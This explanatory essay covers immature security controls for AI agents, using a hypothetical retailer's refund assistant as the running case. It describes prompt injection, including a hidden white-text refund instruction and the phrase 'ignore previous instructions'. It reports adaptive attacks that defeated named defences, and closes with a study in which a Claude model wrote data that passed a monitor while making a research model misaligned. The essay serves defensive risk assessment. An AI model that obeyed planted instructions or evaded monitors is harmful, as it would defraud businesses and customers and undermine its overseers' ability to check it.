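# Immature security controls for AI systems and the duty to give businesses informed risk advice

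## AI systems, security controls and the people who decide about risk

Businesses use AI systems to answer customers, search company records and, increasingly, carry out transactions. Like other computer systems, these attract attackers, so businesses defend them with security controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to make an attack less likely or less harmful. Many controls for AI are immature, meaning that nobody reliably knows how well they work, because tests, standards or a record of use are lacking. Companies still have to decide whether and how to use AI systems, and many depend on in-house or external security professionals to tell them what risks remain.

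### Language models and agents

Most of these systems are built around a language model. Developers train it on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. Given some text (the prompt), the model computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way.

A business that offers a model to its customers adds its own instructions, which the customers do not see. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* gives the example of a fast-food helper restricted to talking about menu items. Before the model runs, the system combines the business's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it has fetched into a single prompt. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre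 (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that a model has no inherent way to tell instructions from data. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

On its own a model produces text and nothing else. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, sets out what such a system adds to the model:

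- Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search of a database or an e-mail account. The model writes out a request, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the prompt for the next step.
- Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier conversations.
- Permissions (the agencies call them privileges) fix which records the agent may read and which actions it may take.

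People set an agent's goal and its trigger, such as an incoming e-mail, and the agent then works without anyone approving each step. An attacker who misleads an agent can therefore cause damage directly, whereas a misled chatbot gives a bad answer that a person still has to act on.

Large companies have adopted agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation had moved past trials and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22% and had hardly changed. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June and found that 42% were testing a few agents, 43% were expanding their use,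 and 15% ran them at scale (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). Because those shares add up to the whole sample, they describe only how far adopters have got and can't be used to estimate how many companies have adopted agents.

Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on who answers. ONS, the UK's Office for National Statistics, found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some AI technology in June 2026, and 18% used language models. An earlier survey of senior executives put AI use among UK firms at around 71%. ONS attributes the gap partly to the question, since executives report whether the firm uses AI anywhere, and partly to the size of the firms sampled. Agents are therefore common in large companies and much rarer elsewhere.

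### The refund assistant

Suppose an online retailer regularly receives e-mails about late parcels and broken goods. Employees read each one, look up the order, check it against the returns policy and issue a refund if the policy allows it. The retailer wants an AI agent to take over reading the e-mails, looking up orders and issuing refunds.

In a routine hypothetical case, a customer e-mails the retailer to say that a kettle arrived cracked. Software puts the retailer's instructions and the customer's e-mail into one prompt. The model first outputs a request for the order record, which the software fetches and adds to the prompt. The model then outputs a refund request, the payment system pays the refund, and the assistant replies to the customer, all without an employee reading anything.

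Several kinds of people might want to interfere with this. A dishonest customer could seek a refund for goods that arrived in perfect order. A fraudster who has never bought anything could try to divert other people's refunds to the fraudster's own account. Criminals could also use the names, addresses and recent purchases in order records to pose as the retailer and cheat its customers. Someone with a grudge might simply want the assistant to pay out wrongly or insult people until the retailer switches it off. At a minimum, these attackers need the address of the customer service inbox, which the retailer publishes on its website.

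### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an AI system reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve this CV for interview. The candidate cannot log in to the recruiter's system and has no need to, because the recruiter feeds the text in. (David C calls this form "indirect" prompt injection.)

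At the retailer, the e-mail about the kettle might continue in white letters on a white background, with a note supposedly from the accounts department saying that the order qualifies for a full refund, which should be paid to the card below. The note goes into the prompt with everything else. If the model then outputs a refund request for that card, the payment system receives a valid instruction from a trusted system. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. Developers can make such attacks harder, but he thinks they may never rule them out.

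A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model past the limits that its developer or operator has set. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to produce material unrelated to shopping, including a list of places to acquire dangerous chemicals. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the result is usually text that the operator did not want. In a prompt injection, the attacker may never interact with the system, and the victim is whoever runs it or relies on it.

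Writers use the term "prompt injection" loosely. Fast Company, for example, applies it to what happened to Rufus, so anyone comparing test results or product claims has to check which attack the writer means. The retailer's case is borderline, since a customer who e-mails the assistant is in a sense its user. It still counts as prompt injection because the retailer wants the assistant to assess the e-mails and never meant the senders to give it orders.

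Some of the stories about these attacks are false. Widely seen posts in 2026 appeared to show McDonald's customer service assistant debugging code. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. Chipotle said much the same about an earlier post involving its own bot. An adviser who opens with such a story and has to withdraw it will find it harder to get businesses to listen to advice about real attacks.

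Attacks *on* AI systems also differ from attacks that people carry out *with* AI, such as using a model to write convincing fake invoices. In December 2025 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft treats the two kinds of attack separately, with the use of AI for defence as a further area. NIST's slides on the profile label these two areas "Securing AI in the enterprise" and "Protecting the enterprise from AI". The refund assistant falls under securing AI, for which the draft's examples include customer service organisations, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fake invoices that a criminal writes with AI and sends to the retailer's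 bookkeeper fall under protecting the enterprise from AI. If the same criminal uses AI to write prompt injections, that is again a matter of securing AI, because the target is the assistant.

NIST still listed the Cyber AI Profile as a draft in August 2026, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder published their *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*.

### Controls, and the risk before and after them

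Passwords, firewalls and backups are security controls that most office workers have come across. A password keeps out people who do not know it. A firewall checks the traffic between a company's network and the internet and blocks what its rules do not allow. Both mainly lower the chance that an attack succeeds. A backup is a second copy of the company's data, and it lowers the harm from a successful attack by letting the company restore what the attacker deleted or locked. Controls need not be technical. A rule that a manager must approve large refunds is also a control.

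Basic security measures are now routine. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 74% of UK businesses had a password policy, and the same share had network firewalls and cloud backups. Of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had any practices or processes for managing its security risks. That figure probably understates how well actual users are prepared, because some of the businesses without such practices were only considering AI and had little yet to protect. Yet News Anyway reports a similar figure from Deloitte's survey of US business leaders whose companies had all at least begun to test AI agents, in which 26% called their risk, security and governance ready for them.

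Risk managers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any controls, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. The retailer's inherent risk comes from an assistant that reads whatever the public sends, has access to every order and has no limit on refunds. Its residual risk is what remains after it adds, say, a filter that screens incoming emails and a cap on each payment. To estimate the residual risk, somebody has to know how much the filter and the cap reduce the inherent risk, and that knowledge is missing when a control is immature.

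### Who takes part in the decision

The *security adviser* examines the system and reports on its risks. The adviser may be an employee, but many firms use an outside consultant. DSIT found that businesses most often named external security or IT consultants and providers as a source of information (27%), while only 1% named the NCSC. So if a warning like David C's reaches companies, many will hear it through an adviser.

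The *risk owner*, rather than the adviser, has the authority to decide about a risk and must answer for the decision. At the retailer this would be the head of customer service, who wants the assistant, pays for it and will have to explain any losses. David C includes risk owners among the people who need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk and that no product removes it.

The *board* sits above the risk owner and decides how much risk the company as a whole is willing to take. In DSIT's survey, 31% of businesses, and 68% of large businesses, gave someone at board level responsibility for security. In a small firm, one person may be the director, the risk owner and the buyer of the software.

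The *supplier* sells the assistant and often builds it on another company's model. It probably knows more than the retailer about how its controls performed in testing, but it also wants the sale. The supplier's own security matters too. A scenario in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners resembles the retailer's plan. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts, and it connects the agent to a third-party scheduling component without reviewing what the component may do. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent's account-management functions, because the agent relies on permissions that were checked only once. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack involves no e-mail. Only 15% of UK businesses, and 48% of large ones, told DSIT that they reviewed the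 risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

The last group is the *customers*, who bear harm from the assistant but had no part in approving it. They gave the retailer their addresses to receive parcels. If an attacker extracts those records through the assistant, the retailer loses some reputation and perhaps some money, while the customers receive fraudulent phone calls. If a refund goes to a stranger's card, the customer who was owed it has to argue for it a second time.

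Teams sometimes start AI work without seeking approval, so the risk owner never hears of the system and cannot decide about it, and the adviser cannot advise on it. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, summarises interviews by the cloud company AWS with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days, and some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS sells AI services and gains when customers approve them quickly, which is a reason to read its account with some care, but the behaviour is easy to believe.

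The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Before it signs a contract, the retailer has to decide whether that guidance allows an assistant that pays out money and reads customer records in response to e-mails from strangers. It will need to know how much current controls protect such a system and what the business must be told before it decides.

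## What makes a security control mature or immature

Security professionals often use the word "mature" for organisations. In June 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, released a maturity framework for companies that run AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The maturity of a single control is a separate matter, since a well-run company can still buy a filter that nobody has tested properly. A control is mature to the extent that it passes four tests:

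- People understand why it works, and can therefore say when it will not.
- Skilled people who neither built it nor sell it have tried to break it with adaptive attacks, which they changed in response to the defence, and have published what they found.
- Testers agree on how to measure it, so that two of them working separately would arrive at about the same figure.
- Businesses have used it for long enough, and reported its failures openly enough, to show how often it fails and how badly.

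If nobody understands why a control works, a good test result covers only the cases tested. Tests need to use adaptive attacks because a real attacker who meets a filter rewords the message and tries again. Researchers have used such attacks to break many AI defences that did well against fixed lists of attacks. Without an agreed measure, a buyer cannot compare one supplier's "99% blocked" with another's "95%", because the suppliers may have counted different things. Experience in use reveals problems that no tester thought of, such as employees switching a control off because it slows them down.

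Few controls pass or fail all four tests outright. Knowing which test a control fails helps an adviser see which part of the residual risk estimate is guesswork.

### Immature, weak, new and badly deployed

People use "immature" loosely for several different faults. The remedies differ, as some controls that the retailer might use for its refund assistant show.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example at the retailer | Remedy |
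|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | Nobody reliably knows how well the control works | A filter for prompt injections that only its seller has tested | Independent adaptive tests |
| Weak | The control is known to stop little | A block on e-mails containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions" | A different control |
| New | The control has been in use for a short time | A refund cap that the payment team programmed last week | Usually just a check that it works |
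| Badly deployed | The control works, but the business has not applied it properly | Payment software without its latest security update | Better management |

The refund cap is new but not immature, because it is an ordinary software rule that an employee can check in a minute by requesting a refund above the limit. The phrase block is weak, and its weakness is well understood. David C warns against filters like this because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

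Encryption is an awkward case for the first of the four tests. Nobody has proved mathematically that AES, a cipher that NIST adopted as a standard in 2001, is unbreakable. Cryptographers rely on it because its design is public, independent researchers have long tried to break it, and its strength has an agreed measure, which is the amount of computation that the best known attack requires. If somebody finds a better attack, that figure falls and everyone can see by how much. Cryptographers also know that encryption usually fails in practice because someone steals the key or a programmer uses the cipher wrongly. AES is therefore mature even though they do not fully understand it. A cipher that one company invented and keeps secret is immature, even if it is strong.

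Spam filters are probabilistic controls, which means they rely on a statistical model and work often but not always. Spammers have been adapting to them for decades, and some spam still arrives. The filters are still mature because mail providers handle enormous volumes of mail and hear from users about mistakes, so they can measure both the spam that gets through and the genuine mail that the filters discard.

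That knowledge is about bulk mail, however, and is little help in judging the risk from one careful e-mail by a fraudster who has studied a company's finance department. A control can be mature against one threat and immature against another. A filter for prompt injections may work much as a spam filter does, but the retailer can't use the spam filter's record to judge how well it will be protected. A missed advertisement wastes a moment of someone's time, while a missed injection may trigger a refund. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it.

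Patching, or installing a supplier's fix for a software flaw, is a mature control. Engineers know why a patch works, and testers can repeat the attack afterwards to confirm that it fails. Businesses still often skip or delay patches because updates interrupt work and occasionally break something. An adviser who finds unpatched payment software at the retailer can name the remedy and say roughly what it will achieve, but no adviser can do the same for the injection filter, however carefully the retailer installs it.

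### How databases keep data apart from instructions

David C explains the difference by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old and has a mature defence. SQL is a language in which software sends commands to a database. Suppose the retailer's website lets customers find their orders by typing in an e-mail address. Badly written software pastes whatever the customer types straight into a command:

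`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ann@example.com'`

This asks for every order placed from Ann's address. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the address early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. Because one always equals one, the condition is true for every order, and the database returns them all.

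A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the email address (`WHERE email = ?`), and the database fixes the command's meaning before it uses the customer's input. It receives that input separately and only compares it with the addresses on file. Whatever an attacker types is therefore treated as an address that matches no order, and cannot become a command.

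Parameterised queries were available for years before most websites used them. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when few sites had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. Such attacks on websites are now rare. As with patching, people had a sound control and neglected it.

A language model has no equivalent of the gap, because the retailer's instructions and the customer's e-mail reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can insert a label telling the model to treat the e-mail as data and not obey it, but the label is only more text in the same sequence. Training can make the model very likely to respect the label, but it cannot stop the e-mail from affecting the output. A parameterised query, by contrast, does stop an address from becoming a command. David C makes the same point about software that tries to detect injections.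 All of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

He therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. At the retailer, the assistant can issue refunds but the sender of an e-mail cannot, so the sender gets the assistant to issue one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in purchasing. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends carefully worded requests that lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look normal and the company is slow to notice.

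Developers can fix the confusion in an ordinary program by making it check whether the person behind each request is entitled to what they ask for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks no such fix exists for them. A model has to work out who is asking for what from a single body of text, part of which the attacker wrote.

### Does it follow that nobody can fix prompt injection?

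Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. A current language model computes its output from one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a difference between instructions and data.
2. An attacker can put text into that sequence, for instance by sending an e-mail.
3. Any text in the sequence can affect the output.
4. Detection, training and labels make the model less likely to follow the attacker's text, but they do not enforce the difference either.
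5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

The premises describe how these systems work and are hard to dispute, but they don't show that every future model will have a successful attack against it. Employees have no built-in barrier between instructions and data either. They read the returns policy and the customer's letter the same way, yet a line in the letter telling staff to pay a different card rarely succeeds. Training might likewise make a model so reliable that attackers stop finding wordings that work, although without a boundary nobody can guarantee this in advance. Developers may also design models that do keep instructions and data apart. David C's wording allows for these possibilities, since he writes about current models and calls it "very possible" that the problem will never go away.

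Even a perfect boundary would solve only part of the retailer's problem. The retailer wants the e-mail to affect what the assistant does, because only a cracked kettle earns a refund. A customer can lie about the kettle without giving the assistant any instructions. The database uses the typed address in one fixed way, but the assistant has to weigh a whole message. The more freely it may do so, the more an attacker can achieve with false statements alone.

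The argument does not prove "never", but it does support a weaker conclusion, which is enough for a business that has to decide this year. Nobody can explain why a particular filter or training method would hold against new wording, so confidence in such controls has to come from tests and experience rather than from the design. In March 2025, Apostol Vassilev, a research supervisor at NIST, went further, saying in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* that attacks exceeded the available defences in both number and power. In August 2026, OWASP was still advising designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

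A business can build the rest of the system so that a fooled model does little damage, and David C regards this as the main line of defence. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who e-mails the retailer can ask for a refund but can't issue one, so an assistant that has read the stranger's e-mail could only ask as well. A system can therefore be secure even if the model in it is flawed. But under this rule the retailer loses the function it wanted, which was to have refunds issued without an employee.

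No security control is perfect. Thieves steal encryption keys and spam filters miss spam, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from prompt injection defences. David C doesn't demand it, and advises against using a language model only where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. To apply that advice, a business needs some idea of how large that risk is. A mail provider can estimate how much spam its filter misses, but the retailer has no comparable figure for its injection filter.

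### What six agencies said about tools, standards and tests

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies reported gaps in the security tools available for AI agents and described the relevant standards as immature. They also said that rules written for human employees do not always carry over to agents.

The agencies' strongest statement is that the limitations of many existing testing methods can leave gaps that make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". These methods can give a different result after a small change of wording, vary from one scenario to the next, and capture only some of the conditions in which a business will run the agent. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies add that an agent may act differently on two occasions even when the prompts look identical, and that a model may change its behaviour during an evaluation.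 If the retailer sends its assistant 200 malicious e-mails and none succeeds, the retailer still won't know what would happen with the same e-mails slightly reworded, or after it connects the assistant to another tool.

Knowledge of real attacks is also incomplete. The agencies observe that established threat catalogues focus on language models, while industry reports focus on people who misuse AI platforms, so some kinds of attack specific to agents may go unrecorded.

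The agencies offer all this as their expert judgement, without test results to support it. They also recommend well over a hundred practices, including filters for prompt injection, without indicating how much each one reduces the risk. If they are right about testing, they could hardly have provided those figures. Their guidance is useful as a list of things to do, but an adviser can't use it to calculate the remaining risk.

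Collins (2026) reports that in January 2026 NIST asked industry for comments on threats to AI agents, technical controls and assessment methods, with replies due in March (*NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*).

### Where the standards stand

Europe has a finished standard for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which ETSI published in December 2025. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. It contains 13 principles that cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. Under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

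Most of the requirements concern what organisations do, such as training staff, assessing threats, keeping records, limiting the system's permissions to what it needs, and planning for incidents. Operators must test the system before putting it into service, but independent testing is only recommended, and the text sets no test method or pass mark. Developers and operators must also ensure that their systems are designed to withstand attacks, but the text does not specify which attacks or how often the system must withstand them. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one's system resisted attacks much better than the other's.

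The standard acknowledges this kind of limit, stating that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. It also requires developers to tell the businesses that run their systems about any threat the developers cannot resolve, and those businesses must then tell their users. ETSI's press release (2026), however, promised a "mature" set of requirements and quoted the chair of the responsible committee as saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in the resulting systems. Buyers should rely on the standard itself, since nothing in its provisions justifies full confidence.

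In the United States, NIST has not yet finished its Cyber AI Profile. The preliminary draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), but NIST was still reviewing the comments that autumn. By then it had renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US government departments must use in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

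NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. It plans five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. When NIST last updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026, the project offered a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but listed no draft for agents. The field also lacks a settled vocabulary. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the corresponding defences, meant to provide a common language, and it is taking comments until 18 December. Until the terms are settled, testers will struggle to agree on how to measure defences against these attacks.

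OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, updated in August 2026, ranks dangers but does not set a standard that a product can meet. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. For this edition, OWASP (2026) also compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of real incidents, and the two differed sharply. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent these attacks, so few clean cases reach a public database.

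That may be right, but the count fits other explanations equally well, so it cannot show whether the defences work. Victims may not notice or report an injection, and criminals may have had little reason to try while few assistants could move money. Expert opinion and incident data matched more closely on "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, which rose from sixth place to third. Security companies sponsor the OWASP project and benefit when businesses worry about the risks it ranks, so the comparison with incidents is a useful check.

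A better record of failures will take time. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how companies should log what their AI systems do. A retailer without such logs may be unable to tell a refund caused by prompt injection from an ordinary mistake, in which case the attack won't be counted in any statistics.

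### What a certificate shows

Suppliers often answer questions about security with a certificate. A certificate records an auditor's finding that something met a list of requirements at the time of the audit. Its value to a buyer depends on what the auditor examined.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To gain the certificate, a company has to show that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. A supplier that does these things is more likely to find and correct its mistakes. But the auditor does not try to break the product, so a supplier could legitimately hold the certificate and still sell an assistant that persistent users without special expertise could talk into paying refunds they aren't owed.

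AIUC-1 comes closer to what the retailer needs to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. Certification includes technical tests of the agent itself, which the supplier must repeat at least every three months. The link with insurance gives the company a reason to care whether certified agents are secure, although it also earns money by certifying them. A pass is evidence that the agent resisted the attacks the testers tried. The value of a pass depends on the testers' skill, how long they had and whether they adapted their attacks to the agent's defences.

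Any certificate can also go out of date if the supplier switches to a newer model or the retailer connects the assistant to a system that the test did not cover. In January, ETSI (2026) acknowledged that one-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and published a method for checking compliance continuously and automatically. This keeps the results current, but it does not measure a control's strength unless the requirements include such a measure.

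An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the supplier of the refund assistant shows the retailer's head of customer service that the supplier runs its AI work in an orderly way. But the retailer has to ask for the test report to find out whether an e-mail can make the assistant pay a stranger. The report should include who attacked the assistant, which version they tested, which tools were connected, how long they had to adapt their attacks, and how often they succeeded.

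## Controls that try to recognise an attack

Developers have four main ways to try to protect the refund assistant by making it, or software around it, recognise malicious e-mails. They add protective instructions to the prompt, such as a warning that e-mails may contain orders the model must ignore. They train the model on examples of attacks until it usually ignores them. They put a separate detector in front of the model to block suspicious e-mails. They also screen the model's training text, because an attacker who plants harmful material there can affect the assistant before it reads any e-mails.

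All four controls are probabilistic, and none removes the weakness that David C described. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, said in June 2026 that it was still unsolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. The controls' test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to defeat them.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The easiest test uses a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. The tester runs each one against the defended system and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. This test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it overstates how well the defence works, because the developers have often seen the same or similar attacks while building it, and because the tester does not adapt the attacks that the defence blocks.

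In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at AI companies, tested 12 recent defences against adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several wordings, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defences by hand. On a selection of scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, the people collectively succeeded in all and the search in 69%.

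| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Protective instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Detector that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |
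| Detector that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and assumed the attacker had ample computing power. Their programs could try many wordings in a scenario, so 96% does not mean that 96 out of 100 malicious e-mails would get through. They also tested each defence largely as its developers had, so the table is a poor basis for comparing defences. But it does show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks gives a buyer almost no evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker.

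Adaptive tests can show that a defence is weak but cannot prove that it is strong. Some testers use a language model to decide whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that such a judge can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

### Protective instructions in the prompt

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special symbols, so that the model can tell it apart and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. At the retailer, the prompt would end with a reminder to assess the refund claim against the returns policy. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with attacks planted in them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence.

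Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of its task, on the assumption that attacks work by distracting the model from it. An attacker can instead present the harmful action as something the task requires, and the reminder does not stop this. Spotlighting works only if the model takes the marks into account, and it may not. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

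Wording the protective instructions more carefully does not seem to solve the problem. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses a program to search for the protective wording that best withstands a collection of attacks, but it failed about as badly as instructions written by hand. A supplier may say that its assistant has a carefully engineered prompt. Such a prompt costs little and may stop careless attempts, but the retailer should not rely on it for more.

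### Training the model to resist

Developers can also plant attacks in training tasks and adjust the model until it does the task and ignores the attack. A business that buys access to a large commercial model usually gets some of this protection by default.

MetaSecAlign is a model trained in this way to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their adaptive search. StruQ, another trained defence, failed in every case they tried, although the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of the right answer. Most of the successful attempts on the trained defences imitated instructions from the system's developer.

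A model trained to resist attacks gets good at resisting the ones in its training data, but a new attack may have little in common with them. Researchers in image recognition had already found that training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures failed as soon as attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack they generated.

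Collecting more examples may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A supplier's claim to have trained on a million attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the supplier can also show how much the attacks differ.

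### Separate detectors

A detector is usually a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. If the detector flags an e-mail, the system blocks it or passes it to an employee. Detectors are popular because a business can add one without changing the main model.

Nasr and colleagues tested four of these detectors. Their search program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The test favoured the attacker, because the program received the detector's confidence score after each try and a fraudster e-mailing the retailer would not. But people in the competition, who often had little feedback, also got hundreds of attacks past the detectors.

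Many of those attacks read like ordinary office notes about a policy or procedure, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop genuine notes. This would be a serious problem for the retailer, because its customers' e-mails are full of instructions. For example, a customer whose card has expired may legitimately ask for the refund to go to a new one. Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 e-mails a day and a strict detector wrongly stops 2% of them. Employees must then read 40 genuine e-mails a day, or those customers will get no answer. The head of customer service will soon want the detector made less strict.

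Some detectors rely on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of interference. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's task with a harmless request to summarise in the second run. If both runs produce the same action, the action probably came from an instruction in the material rather than from the user. When the attacker did not know how MELON worked, the search succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time, because the attacker could write text that had different effects in the two runs. A business should assume that attackers will learn how a widely sold product works.

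Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The retailer will probably receive many of these, copied from the internet by people who give up after one or two tries.

### Why layers fail together

Suppliers often combine several of these controls. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes model training, detectors and safeguards elsewhere in the system, and argues that together they make attacks harder and more expensive. This argument holds for attackers with little to gain, such as a fraudster who won't spend a week trying to get one £40 refund.

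However, it is easy to overestimate the benefit of a second filter. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of malicious e-mails. Together they miss 1% only if the e-mails that get past the first filter are no more likely than others to get past the second. If 60% of the malicious e-mails that get past the first also get past the second, 6% get through both. A salesperson may still multiply the two miss rates and promise 1%, which is a sixth of the true figure in this example.

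Developers built three of the four detectors in the study in much the same way, by training a small language model on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Detectors trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks. The main model may miss them too, since an attack can read like a routine office note.

An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that every layer misses. The attacker's program discards any wording that a layer stops and keeps working on the rest. Adding a filter may make the search take longer, but any attack it finds will still fool all the layers at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks kept getting past the model and every detector, even when they combined several detectors. A cap on the size of a refund works differently because an attacker cannot raise it by rewording a request.

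### Screening training data

Developers train models on more text than people could read, so they use automated monitors to find material that might teach a model harmful behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not want. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it produced harmless-looking data that did both.

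The experiment shows the same weakness as in the e-mail detectors, since a writer who could practise against the monitor learned to get past it. It does not show that anyone has got such data into a commercial product. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided and never deployed the resulting models, and Anthropic uses screening as only one of several defences.

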